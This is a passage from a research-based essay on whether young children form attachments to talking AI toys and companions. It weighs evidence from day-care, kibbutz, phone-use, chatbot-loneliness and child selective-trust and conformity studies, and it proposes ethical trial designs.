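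He calls these companions "hyper attachment" targets and expects them to draw unusually strong responses. They answer and approve, seem to understand without judging, and are always there, a combination few people can offer. He is most tentative about whether they provide a secure base, which he infers from effects on the rest of users' lives. In one six-week study, for example, students given a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one.

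Khan and Blagrove consider much the same grief and conclude that it shows only an affectional tie, not an attachment, because nobody offered the mourners an equivalent replacement or tested whether they used the companion for security. Their argument about the secure base is the stronger one, since an app might help a student settle in at university by giving her good advice without serving as her secure base.

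It is harder to say whether AI companions serve as a safe haven. Relief from loneliness in an experiment doesn't show that people seek out their own companion when they are afraid, but some users do report turning to it when they need support. The stricter standard is also more demanding than the one most people apply to each other. They would accept that a woman was attached to her husband without asking her to choose between him and an exact copy. Still, people give names and genders to robot vacuum cleaners, so affectionate talk about a machine is weak evidence of attachment, and it seems reasonable to ask for more.

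De Freitas's evidence includes no young children; the youngest people in it are the 13- to 17-year-olds in a US survey of 1,060 teenagers. Of these, 12% had used an AI companion for emotional or mental health support, and a third had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation. The last figure casts doubt on the idea that machines only fill gaps that people leave, though it doesn't show whom the teenagers passed over, or how often.

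Some differences between a four-year-old and these users may make her more likely to become attached, and others less likely. She may find it easier to believe that the toy loves her, and she is still learning whom she can rely on. But she didn't choose the toy out of loneliness, as some adults choose a companion, and she usually has someone nearby who can pick her up. The adult findings are a good reason to study young children, but we can't reliably predict from them what those studies would find.

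### An invented case and a fair test

Asha, an invented four-year-old, has had a talking toy otter called Pim for five months. She asks for Pim every evening, takes it to her grandparents' house, and cried for most of an hour one night when its internet connection failed, so she has formed a bond with it. Her parents then borrow a second otter of the same model, equally worn but with no record of her. With both otters on the shelf for two weeks, she picks Pim nearly every time, so the bond is selective.

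Her parents also have her wear a heart-rate band at night. After a bad dream she settles faster with Pim than with no toy, but just as fast with the borrowed otter. The calming does not depend on Pim, so this is not an affective social bond. When she falls off her scooter with Pim and her father equally near, she runs to her father, or to the babysitter if he is at work. At a new playgroup she is no bolder with Pim than without it. By the four questions, she has an affiliative preference for Pim, meaning that Pim is her favourite toy.

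The case would be different if Asha took her bad dreams to Pim rather than the babysitter when her parents were out, would not accept the borrowed otter in its place, and went much further from the door at playgroup when Pim was on the bench. She would then be attached to Pim, whatever the heart-rate readings showed. Yet she might still go to her father whenever he was at home. The four questions classify one tie at a time, so finding out whether a machine has become a child's primary attachment figure also requires seeing which one the child goes to when the machine and the parent are both within reach.

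It would be wrong to frighten a child or take her toy away to get that comparison. Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against staging separations between children and machines, and recommend watching interruptions that happen anyway. Children also experience stress that researchers don't cause, for example at vaccinations. *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* describes a 2025 study at a working vaccination site, in which children met a robot while they queued. A parent stayed beside or behind the child, and the researchers told the children they could stop at any time.

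A study of attachment could build on this by recruiting children who had owned a talking toy for several months and were due for two injections. A coin toss would decide whether each child had her own toy at the first appointment or the second, with an identical toy that had no history with her at the other. Her parent would be there both times. A camera would record whom or what she looked at and reached for around the time of the needle, and how long she took to settle. If she asked for her own toy, she would get it at once, and the request would count as a result. If a child reached past her parent for her own toy but not for the copy, that would be the first good evidence that a machine can be a young child's preferred safe haven.

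To test whether the toy serves as a secure base, the same children could visit an unfamiliar playroom with a parent seated throughout and the toy switched on or off. The researchers would measure how far each child ventured and how long she worked on a hard puzzle. *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (2026) measured persistence in children aged 18 to 24 months, so the method may suit even toddlers. The toy would have to stay quiet in some sessions, because encouragement can keep a child going whether or not she is attached to whoever gives it. Khan and Blagrove also warn that parents who agree at the start cannot know how strong a bond will become, so researchers should ask for consent again later. Researchers also have good reason to rely on film, because repeatedly asking a child how much she loves the toy could strengthen the feeling.

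A parent's presence protects the child but makes a weaker attachment to a machine harder to see, because most children will go straight to the parent. The test would therefore be better at detecting a machine that is the child's main attachment figure than one that ranks third or fourth. To find weaker attachments, parents could keep a diary of what their child does when the battery dies or the company's servers go down. Researchers would not need to stage these interruptions, because they happen in ordinary use.

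## Does a bond with an AI weaken the bond with parents?

Children can be attached to several people at once, so a girl who became attached to a talking bear could stay just as attached to her father. The bear might still weaken their bond in three ways. It could take up time she would otherwise spend with him. She could start going to the bear when she is scared or hurt, even when he is in the room. Or, if the bear settles her, he could become slower to notice when she is upset and worse at working out why. These are all forms of displacement, but one can happen without the others. If her father gives her the bear during her usual half-hour of cartoons, she spends no less time with him. But if she then cuts her finger and tells only the bear, he loses a chance to comfort her, even though their time together hasn't changed.

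No published study seems to have followed young children with AI toys for long enough to measure any of these losses. Most of the evidence is about other things that separate or distract children and parents from each other, such as nurseries, phones and televisions, or about people past early childhood who talk to chatbots.

### Day care and the kibbutz

In the 1980s psychologists had much the same argument about day care. Some feared that babies who spent long days away from their mothers would not learn to trust them, and that the mothers would not learn to read their babies' signals. The US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) began a large study to find out. According to Psychiatric Times, researchers assessed a socially and racially diverse group of more than 1,300 children from ten sites around the country at home, in child care and in standard tests. Until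 age four and a half, the children averaged about 27 hours a week in someone else's care.

The NICHD Early Child Care Research Network's *Child Care and Mother–Child Relations* (2005) reports on babies who went through the Strange Situation with their mothers at 15 months. None of the child care features recorded (quality, type, hours, starting age and stability) predicted on its own whether a baby was secure with her mother. They mattered only in combination with the mother's sensitivity. Babies of less sensitive mothers were less likely to be secure if they also had poor child care, more than one arrangement, or more than about ten hours of care a week. At age three, long hours were again linked to insecurity only when the mother was less sensitive.

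*Child Care Not Seen Hurting Bond With Mother* (Cohen, 1996) reported the first of these results, but its headline gave only the reassuring half. The other half is more relevant to AI toys. If machines affect children as day care does, the children at risk are those whose parents already respond poorly, as Haidt fears, and the children of devoted parents are safer than Bryson's worry about predictable machines would suggest.

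The NICHD researchers also filmed mothers playing with their children. When children spent more hours in care, their mothers were less sensitive and the children were less engaged with them. Mothers may get out of practice, or, because families chose their own child care, mothers who found their babies harder to enjoy may have chosen longer hours. The link faded as the children grew, and family circumstances mattered more. Mothers who worked in partnership with their child's carers were more supportive and sensitive, which is mildly encouraging for the idea of a robot nurse that reports to a parent.

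The reassurance probably has a limit. *Very extensive nonmaternal care predicts mother–infant attachment disorganization* (Hazen, Allen and colleagues, 2014) examined two samples, one from the NICHD study, and found that the risk of disorganised attachment rose steeply once a baby spent more than about 60 hours a week away from her mother. That is most of a baby's waking life. Any toy now takes up far less time, but a machine that served as main carer would easily exceed the threshold.

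Children can spend long hours in day care and grow fond of their teachers without those bonds replacing the ones with their parents. The Abecedarian Project, an American experiment that began in the 1970s, gave children from poor families good full-day care from early infancy. Researchers later put the children in a mildly stressful situation with both their mother and a favourite day-care teacher in the room. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* reports that the children overwhelmingly stayed near their mothers and also went to them for help with a tricky problem.

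Other carers did seem to weaken the tie to parents in one case. On many Israeli kibbutzim, babies used to sleep together in a children's house. Their parents spent the late afternoon and evening with them, put them to bed and went home. At night, a couple of watchwomen, who changed weekly, looked after all the children on the kibbutz and listened for crying over an intercom. In 1994, Abraham Sagi, Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared 23 babies who slept this way with 25 kibbutz babies who slept at home. Both groups spent their days in similar infant houses. Of the babies who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept in the children's house.

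The researchers found no difference between the groups in the babies' temperament, their daytime care or the way their mothers played with them, which leaves the parents' absence at night as the most likely explanation. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study included only 48 babies and did not assign them to groups at random. Still, the finding suggests that warm afternoons with their parents did not fully make up for that absence.

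With an AI bear at bedtime, as in the children's house, the parent may never hear that the child woke up, but the two differ in most other ways. The watchwoman was often slow to come and was nearly a stranger to the child, whereas the bear answers at once in a familiar voice. A four-year-old can also get out of bed and find her parents, which a baby in a children's house could not do. So the child with the bear would probably have better nights than the kibbutz babies had. But compared with a child without the bear, she would have fewer chances to learn that her father comes when she is frightened, and those chances matter a lot if Bowlby was right about how children form expectations of their carers.

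Children who spend more time away from their parents may rely more on comfort objects. Among three-year-old twins in day care, 35.6% of those who stayed all day were attached to a blanket, soft toy or similar object, compared with 27.3% of those who stayed half the day, according to *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*. Group size and the number of children per teacher made no difference. A strong bond with a toy could therefore be a result of distance from parents rather than a cause of it. It is similarly unclear whether a bond with a chatbot causes distance from parents or results from it.

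### Phones, televisions and talk

Mobile phones are the best-studied threat to a parent's responsiveness. In 2015 Jenny Radesky and colleagues published an analysis of videos they had made of 225 mothers trying various foods with their children, who were about six. The researchers did not mention phones, but nearly a quarter of the mothers used one. Those mothers started 20% fewer spoken exchanges with their children than the others, and 39% fewer non-verbal ones, such as a smile or a touch.

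Those mothers may have been less talkative to begin with. A 2017 experiment by Jessa Reed, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff avoids this problem. They asked 38 mothers to teach their two-year-olds two made-up verbs, and phoned each mother during one of the lessons. The children learned the verb from the uninterrupted lesson but not the other, though they had heard both equally often. The interruption caused the failure, but disrupting one short lesson is very different from weakening a child's confidence in her mother.

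Evidence on attachment itself is only correlational. A 2025 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* pooled 21 studies, with nearly 15,000 participants, of parents' device use in front of children under five. More use was associated with slightly weaker attachment, with a correlation of about −0.1. If 60% of children were secure and half of all parents were heavy phone users, a correlation of this size would mean that about 65% of light users' children were secure, compared with about 55% of heavy users' children. That difference would be worth preventing if phones caused it. But parents also reach for their phones when a child is being difficult, and other researchers have found influence in both directions over several months.

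Television occupies the child and often the parent too. Heather Kirkorian and colleagues observed 51 parents, each with a child aged one, two or three, in a playroom for an hour, with an adult programme on in the background for half the time. While it was on, the parents spent about a fifth less time talking to their children. Mary Brushe and colleagues studied 220 Australian families at home, fitting young children with small recorders every six months. At age three, each extra minute of screen time in a day was associated with about seven fewer words from adults, five fewer sounds or words from the child and one fewer exchange between them. The playroom experiment makes it likely that screens cause some of this reduction. The Australian figures are daily totals, so they already count any talk that families caught up on later in the day.

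An AI toy could work like either device. Like a television, it holds the child's attention, but it also answers her. It frees the parent, who may rest, cook or pick up a phone. A toy that let a mother work undisturbed for an hour might make her more responsive at dinner. If she also spent dinner on her phone because the child seemed happy with the toy, it would have made her less responsive, even though the child never came to prefer the toy to her mother.

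### What happens to people who talk to chatbots

The published observations of AI toys in families contain little about parents. The Cambridge study of Gabbo filmed single play sessions. In Shah and Murphy-Reuter's story of Gremmy, one of the children casually mentioned, days later, something the toy had taught her. This detail points away from displacement, because she brought what she heard from the toy into a conversation with a person. Shah and Murphy-Reuter present this as one family's experience, and they list children's relationships with parents and siblings among the topics researchers still need to study.

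There is much more evidence about teenagers and adults. In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Yet about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must also have had a close human friend. In most countries, more of those who used AI as a companion rated its companionship as medium than as high or low.

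*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) gives some support to the view that parents matter more to young people's wellbeing than machines do. In the survey it reports, household finances, safety at home and the relationship with a main caregiver were all more closely tied to wellbeing than online habits were. Young people who fared well on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who fared badly on all three. Most of the samples were online panels that don't represent a whole country's youth, and a single survey can't establish cause and effect.

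The link between AI friendship and loneliness could arise in at least three ways. Lonely teenagers may turn to AI because they have nobody to talk to. Talking to AI may take up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or something else, such as a move to a new town, may make them lonely and leave them with time for a chatbot. Gallup's researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their findings. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or heartbreak. Replika users' Reddit posts also contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups.

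For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more at one survey felt more isolated at the next. However, the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that 979 of the 2,149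 participants completed all four surveys.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that critics of AI companions cite most often, but it is weaker evidence on this question than it appears. In the study, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But time spent was not randomly assigned, so this finding is a correlation, and lonelier people may have talked for longer. People's initial loneliness and sociability predicted their final levels far better than time spent did.

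Across the whole group, loneliness and socialising with people both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, because everybody in the trial used a chatbot. De Freitas makes the same criticism of both the trial and the twelve-month panel. He also describes a smaller trial with a comparison group, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships with people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

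These results don't support the claim that a few minutes a day with a chatbot drives adults away from other people. Heavier, longer use could have a different effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less and less, but they showed growing signs of attachment to it and became keener to have AI companionship in future. A month of extensive use had no measurable benefit for their psychological or social health. If children respond similarly, the fact that a child keeps going back to an AI toy doesn't show that it is doing her good.

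Users' reports are more positive. McLean's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* cites a survey of 1,006 Replika users, mostly students, in which 8% said the companion had displaced their relationships with people. The figure was 13% among those in crisis, but that group seems to have been the 30 users who said Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide, so 13% would be four people. About three times as many users said Replika had helped their human relationships as said it had displaced them. However, people who are fond of a companion may be poor judges of whether it has harmed them.

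De Freitas suggests that users who feel they must look after a needy AI companion may have less care left for other people, though he has not tested this. Among young children, a younger brother or a friend would be more likely than a parent to receive less care, since a four-year-old does not usually look after their parents.

None of these results can be applied directly to toddlers. Teenagers normally start to confide less in their parents and more in their friends, so an AI that takes up a 16-year-old's evenings mostly replaces time with friends. A two-year-old depends on her parents, and they decide when she has the toy. She is also still forming her expectations of them, which could make her more vulnerable than an adult whose relationships are settled. The studies of older users also mostly measure loneliness. A toddler can't fill in a loneliness questionnaire, and a child who never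 felt lonely could still be unsure whether her mother would come when she needed her.

### A toddler's day in words

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the AI replaces. Recordings of American families suggest that a young child hears about 12,000 words from adults in a 12-hour day. Suppose a two-year-old spends all 12 waking hours at home with a parent. The hourly figures below are invented, but they add up to 12,000 words.

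| Part of the day | Hours | Parent's words per hour | Parent's words per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, books, bath and play together | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Parent nearby but busy | 5 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Playing alone | 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Television | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Whole day | 12 | 1,000 on average | 12,000 |

If the child uses an AI toy for an hour a day and her parent says nothing during that hour, the number of words she loses depends on what the toy replaces. She loses 2,000 words, or 17% of the day's total, if it replaces an hour together, 400 (about 3%) if it replaces television, and 300 (2.5%) if it replaces playing alone. For families who use the toy in place of screens, the loss of talk could be very small. Playing alone has its own value, though, and a toy that fills every quiet hour would take that away, a loss this word count doesn't include.

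Changes in how much the parent talks can easily outweigh the lost hour. If the toy makes the parent talk a quarter less during the four hours together, the child loses another 2,000 words, as many as if the toy had replaced one of those hours. A parent who rests while the toy replaces an hour of solitary play could also talk more. Saying 75 more words in each of the four hours together, which takes about half a minute per hour, would make up the 300 lost words.

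A word count like this barely reflects comfort. Suppose a child is upset ten times a day and each upset takes three minutes to soothe. If she takes half of them to the toy, she loses 15 minutes with her parent, or 500 words, about 4% of the total. But she also loses half of that day's chances to find that her parent helps when she is upset. The kibbutz babies' nights would have looked just as harmless in a word count, because parents say very little in the middle of the night.

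### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could answer most of this with a randomised trial of families who have a two- or three-year-old and already plan to buy a talking toy, so that no child receives one her parents had not meant to give her. Each family would get one of three versions: the toy as sold, a version that talks and plays in the same way but calls a parent whenever the child is hurt or frightened, or the same soft toy with no electronics. Families in the third group would get a talking toy after a year.

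Each kind of displacement needs its own measure. The child would wear a recorder in her clothes one day a month to measure how much she and her parents talked. Parents would note whom or what she went to when she was upset, and researchers could film her at a routine vaccination with both her parent and her toy within reach. To see whether the parents had changed, observers who didn't know which toy the family had would watch them play with the child while the toy was out of the house. After a year, another observer would spend a few hours in the home and rate the child's security with each parent by sorting 90 descriptions of behaviour from most to least like her (the Attachment Q-sort).

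The trial would need about 385 children in each of three groups, or 1,155 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of secure children from 60% to 50% at the usual level of statistical significance. That is nearly the size of the NICHD study. Finding out whether the toys harm mainly the children of less sensitive parents, as the NICHD results suggest, would take even more families. The researchers would also have to analyze every family in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if it stopped using the toy after a month. Otherwise they would be comparing families who stayed interested in the toy with families who lost interest.

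If parents talked less but children's comfort-seeking and security did not change, the concern would be more about language than attachment. If children with the ordinary talking toy went to their parents less often when upset, but children whose toy called a parent did not, makers could fix the problem by having the toy call a parent. If both talking toys made children less secure, calling a parent would not be enough, and the case for keeping such toys away from two-year-olds would be much stronger.

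## Does affection make children believe and obey?

A child with a talking toy hears it every day, even if she stays close to her parents. Her affection for the toy gives power to whoever controls it only if that affection makes her believe or obey the toy. Children often do one without the other. A four-year-old can believe her mother that sugar is bad for her teeth and still take the biscuit, and she can tidy up for a babysitter whose ghost stories she doesn't believe.

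### How researchers test whom a child believes

Psychologists study selective trust mostly with one simple experiment. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version, which runs roughly like this:

1. Two people name things the child already knows. One calls a ball a ball and a cup a cup, and the other gets them wrong.
2. A researcher brings out something the child has almost certainly never seen, such as a plumbing part, and may ask which of the two people she would like to ask about it.
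3. Each person gives the object a different made-up name. One calls it a "snegg" and the other a "yoon".
4. The researcher asks the child what she thinks it is called.

The child can't already know the answer, so her choice shows whom she believes. From about age four, children reliably believe the person who was right about the ball. They also tend to believe people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar.

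Children also prefer speakers who give them more information. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) tested 225 children aged 4 to 11 with one speaker who said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" and another who said "a dibleur is a bird". Even the four-year-olds preferred the more informative speaker, though they had no evidence that she was right, and children stopped preferring her only when her claims were clearly wrong. A chatbot almost always gives an answer, so it may start with an advantage over a father who admits that he isn't sure.

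Familiarity can outweigh accuracy in the youngest children. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) compared children's trust in a teacher from their own preschool with their trust in a teacher they had never met. Children aged three, four and five all preferred the teacher they knew. Some of them then heard her give the wrong names for ordinary objects. The three-year-olds' preference hardly changed, while the older children, especially the five-year-olds, trusted her less. If toys are like teachers in this respect, a three-year-old might go on believing a familiar toy after it had been plainly wrong. However, a child can know a teacher well without loving her, so the study doesn't show whether affection has the same effect.

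### Attachment and a mother's word

The best evidence on attachment itself comes from *Young children's trust in their mother's claims* (Corriveau, Harris and colleagues, 2009), which covers 147 children who had gone through the Strange Situation with their mothers at 15 months. When the children were just over four, each child sat across a table from their mother and a stranger. The two women gave different made-up names, or different uses, for odd objects such as a toilet flapper and a cocktail pourer.

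About a year later, the same children looked at computer-made pictures that each blended two familiar things. Some were an even mixture, such as half cow and half horse, and the mother named one animal while the stranger named the other. Others mostly showed one thing, such as a picture that was three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish. The mother had instructions to call that one a fish, while the stranger called it a bird. A child who agreed with her mother had to go against most of what she could see.

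The table shows the share of all questions on which children chose to ask their mother or agreed with her. An even split would be 50%.

| Attachment at 15 months | Children | New objects | Even mixtures | Lopsided pictures (mother probably wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 96 | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| Avoidant | 26 | 58% | 47% | 34% |
| Ambivalent | 9 | 74% | 72% | 58% |
| Disorganised | 16 | 63% | 52% | 52% |

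Secure children favoured their mother on the new objects and the even mixtures, where they had no other evidence, and favoured the stranger on the lopsided pictures, which supported the stranger's answer. Avoidant children also favoured the stranger on the lopsided pictures, but had no reliable preference for their mother on the new objects or the even mixtures. Ambivalent children relied on their mother most. Only the ambivalent and disorganised groups did not reliably favour the stranger when the mother was probably wrong.

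Between the new objects and the lopsided pictures, reliance on the mother fell by 23 points among secure children and by 24 among avoidant ones. The statistical test showed no sign that one group adjusted more than another. The groups differed in how much they relied on her overall, and the secure children happened to start above an even split and finish below it. Corriveau and colleagues call the secure children's approach flexible, which may slightly overstate how it differed from the other children's.

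The result for ambivalent children matters most to anyone worried about deference, but it is based on nine children. Together they made 36 judgments about the lopsided pictures and agreed with their mother in about 19. Corriveau and colleagues advise caution about this group, although it consistently preferred the mother in the other two tasks.

The mothers were always compared with a stranger, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity alone, as it could with the teachers. But familiarity doesn't easily explain why avoidant children relied on their mothers less, since they presumably knew their mothers about as well as the other children did. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the children's vocabulary and the family's social class, though it could still partly reflect temperament.

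All of these children were attached to their mothers, as researchers use the word, so the claim that children believe those they are attached to is too simple. How much a child defers seems to depend on what sort of attachment she has. Even a secure attachment had a fairly small effect. When secure children had to say which name for a new object was right, they chose their mother's 63% of the time, and a coin toss would have managed 50%. (The name of a toilet flapper may not be something a four-year-old cares much about.)

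If attachments to machines worked the same way, a child who felt secure with an AI would believe it about things she couldn't check, and doubt it when she could see it was wrong. A child who felt anxious about it might defer to it more. Researchers have often linked ambivalent attachment to inconsistent care, and a toy that begs a child to stay, then stops talking when the month's free hours run out, seems similar. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that a child can form either a secure or an ambivalent attachment to a toy.

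### Whether children believe machines

By the age of five, children mostly believe a machine that gets things right and doubt one that gets things wrong. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then name new ones. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Older children distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate person about equally, but younger children trusted the inaccurate person more than the inaccurate robot. Li suggests in Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* that children rely more on evidence of reliability as they get older.

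A harder test makes children choose between an accurate robot and an inaccurate person. *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023) reports that Canadian five-year-olds learned more new words from the robot, while three-year-olds accepted words from both equally often. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found similar results when the robot and the person gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed which one was accurate but hesitated to side with a robot against a person. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, although it showed few signs of having a mind.

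Three-year-olds can tell an accurate robot from an inaccurate one when no person is involved. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, showed 102 of them pairs of robots or plainer machines. The children preferred names from an accurate robot, and the preference was stronger if they thought the devices had minds. So in the other experiments, three-year-olds seem to hold back because they are reluctant to abandon a person. This reluctance gives parents of very young children some protection, though it may fade within two years.

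In the University of Oxford dissertation *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, Mao (2025) had 107 Chinese children aged four to six hear a robot and a person disagree about the names of objects, physics, living things and mathematics. The robot was accurate for half of the children, and the person was accurate for the rest. Children generally preferred whichever had been accurate. The exception was physics, where children tended to choose to ask the robot even when it had been wrong, but then accepted the person's answer. Children who were better at working out what others think and want were more cautious about believing the accurate robot.

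Some children favour a machine over a person before they have seen whether it is accurate. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed 90 Chinese children aged four to six, and 30 adults, videos in which a smart speaker and a young woman gave conflicting names for new objects, or conflicting advice on how to behave at the festival of an invented people. Participants tended to believe the smart speaker. This preference was stronger at six than at four or five, and strongest in adults. Participants were also keener to ask the smart speaker about objects than about customs. In a second experiment, with children aged three to five and another 30 adults, the preference disappeared when the smart speaker gave inaccurate answers, though three-year-olds were slower to notice accuracy.

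Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, describes another study, in which children aged three to six also tended to favour robots. *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, however, reports that four-year-olds preferred to ask a person and that an increasing preference for technology appeared only at five.

Affection can't explain why children believed a smart speaker they had seen for a few minutes in a video. They probably thought that smart speakers know things, which is also the most likely reason adults believed it even more readily. Whoever controls a popular talking machine may therefore already have some influence over what children believe, even if no child loves it.

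Children's skill at spotting mistakes is also a weaker defence than it looks. It protects them from a machine that calls a ball a shoe, but current AI systems rarely make such obvious mistakes. A well-made toy would be right about dinosaurs, sums and the weather for months, and a child who judged it by its record could reasonably believe what it said about her neighbours' religion too. Somebody who wanted to mislead her could slant only what she couldn't check.

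### Studies of closeness

In most of these experiments, a child spends a few minutes with an unfamiliar machine, so they provide little evidence about what happens when she is fond of it. A few studies come closer to testing this, either by measuring the child's attachments to people or by letting her get to know a robot.

In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven or nine played a guessing game, once with an adult and once with a small humanoid robot. A researcher hid a doll under one of two boxes, the adult or robot guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner was always right at first, then became unreliable, and later was right again. The researchers counted how many turns the child took to start copying the partner's guesses, to stop, and to start again. On the whole, children trusted the robot about as much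 as the adult.

The researchers also scored the quality of the children's attachment relationships by showing them pictures of a child parting from a carer and asking how that child felt and what she would do. Within the four age groups, seven of the 48 correlations between these scores and trust in the adult were statistically significant, most of them among the three-year-olds. Only one of the 48 correlations with trust in the robot was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Secure relationships with people may therefore make very young children more willing to trust a new person but not a new robot. However, each age group had only 17 to 23 children, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The scores also measure attachment to people, so they can't show how attachment to the robot would affect trust.

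*A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* describes one of the few experiments with repeated contact. Over two months, 17 preschool children had eight sessions with Green, a furry robot that swapped stories with them while a hidden operator chose its lines. When interviewed, 87.5% of the children called Green a friend. They borrowed characters and plots from its stories, and some retold whole stories without being asked.

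In the second half of the study, Green matched its stories to the language level of some children but not others. Compared with the first half, the children who got matched stories copied more of its phrases and the others copied fewer. The two groups gave similar answers about how much they liked the robot, so copying seems to have depended more on whether the stories suited the child than on how fond the child was of Green. This is uncertain because the study had few children and nearly all of them liked the robot. Repeating a phrase is also not the same as believing a claim.

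Asking children how close they feel to a robot may not be a good way to measure attachment. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, children rated a robot about as close to them as a pet, a favourite toy or a parent, but not as close as their best friend. The scale probably doesn't measure attachment, since it placed parents level with the robot and below the best friend.

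There is some evidence that children judge kindness and knowledge separately. *The Minds That Matter* reports that children regarded a robot with a "Mind" as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, while they saw a robot with a "Heart" as benevolent. If that holds for toys they own, a child could grow attached to a toy without turning to it for information. But the makers of current AI toys want them to be both clever and kind. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) warns that a system that talks fluently and responds like a person can come to feel "both authoritative and emotionally safe".

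No published selective-trust experiment seems to have used a toy that runs on a language model. The nearest evidence concerns children's use of conversational AI more generally. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) cites research in which children who used an AI over a longer period changed their follow-up behaviour according to how accurate its answers seemed. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which children judged assistants such as Alexa mainly by competence and predictability, and changed their trust most when they learned where the information came from. Both findings are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that children keep judging a machine after the novelty wears off. Neither shows whether a child who adored the machine would judge it less strictly.

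### Doing what a machine says

A child may go along with a machine without believing it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a target line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the time, people gave a wrong answer too, although the right one was obvious. They were often trying to fit in, so their answers don't show what they believed.

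*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with three small robots in place of the actors. Forty-three children aged seven to nine took what they thought was an eye test, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. On 12 of the 18 turns, all three robots gave the same wrong answer before the child spoke. Occasionally a robot turned to look at the child after answering, to add a little pressure.

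Children who worked alone scored about 87%, and those with the robots scored about 75%. On the 12 turns when the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. The children were no less accurate when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. Still, the gap in scores means that the robots swayed them on fewer than one answer in five. Adults who took the same test gave in to human actors but not to robots.

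Vollmer and colleagues couldn't compare the robots with other children, because it is difficult to get several children to act convincingly. They also accept that the robots may have gained authority from the adult who brought them in. Affection is very unlikely to have played a part, since the child had never met the robots and they ignored her when she came in. The pressure also came from a group, which a single toy can't reproduce, though a talking bear, a speaker and a tablet in the same home that all run on the same model might.

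Children also tend to follow a robot's suggestions when they have little reason to refuse. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, researchers varied the robot's manner, expecting this to affect how readily children accepted its suggestions and requests. The robot's manner made no significant difference, and compliance was close to the maximum. A game about finding a key is a poor test of obedience, because a child who follows the robot is mostly playing. A better test would have the robot ask for something the child didn't want to do, or something her mother had forbidden.

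Researchers have studied attachment and obedience to parents for longer. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* distinguishes willing compliance, in which a child does as a parent asks because she wants to, from coerced compliance, in which she wants a reward or fears punishment. If love leads to obedience, it presumably does so by making children willing. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* (Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues, 2013) reviews early studies in which securely attached babies did what their mothers asked more often than insecurely attached ones.

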